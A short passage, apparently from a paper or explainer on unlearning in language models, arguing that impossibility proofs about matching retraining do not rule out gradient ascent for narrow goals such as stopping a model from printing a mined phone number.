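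These proofs require a method to match retraining for every possible dataset and request, so they don't show that gradient ascent must fail on a particular language model, and they don't apply to a developer who only wants the model to stop printing a phone number. They also assume that the forget set consists of real training examples. A mined phone number may be only a fragment of a training example, or the model may have made it up, so a developer with a mined set often has even less information than the methods in the proofs are given.
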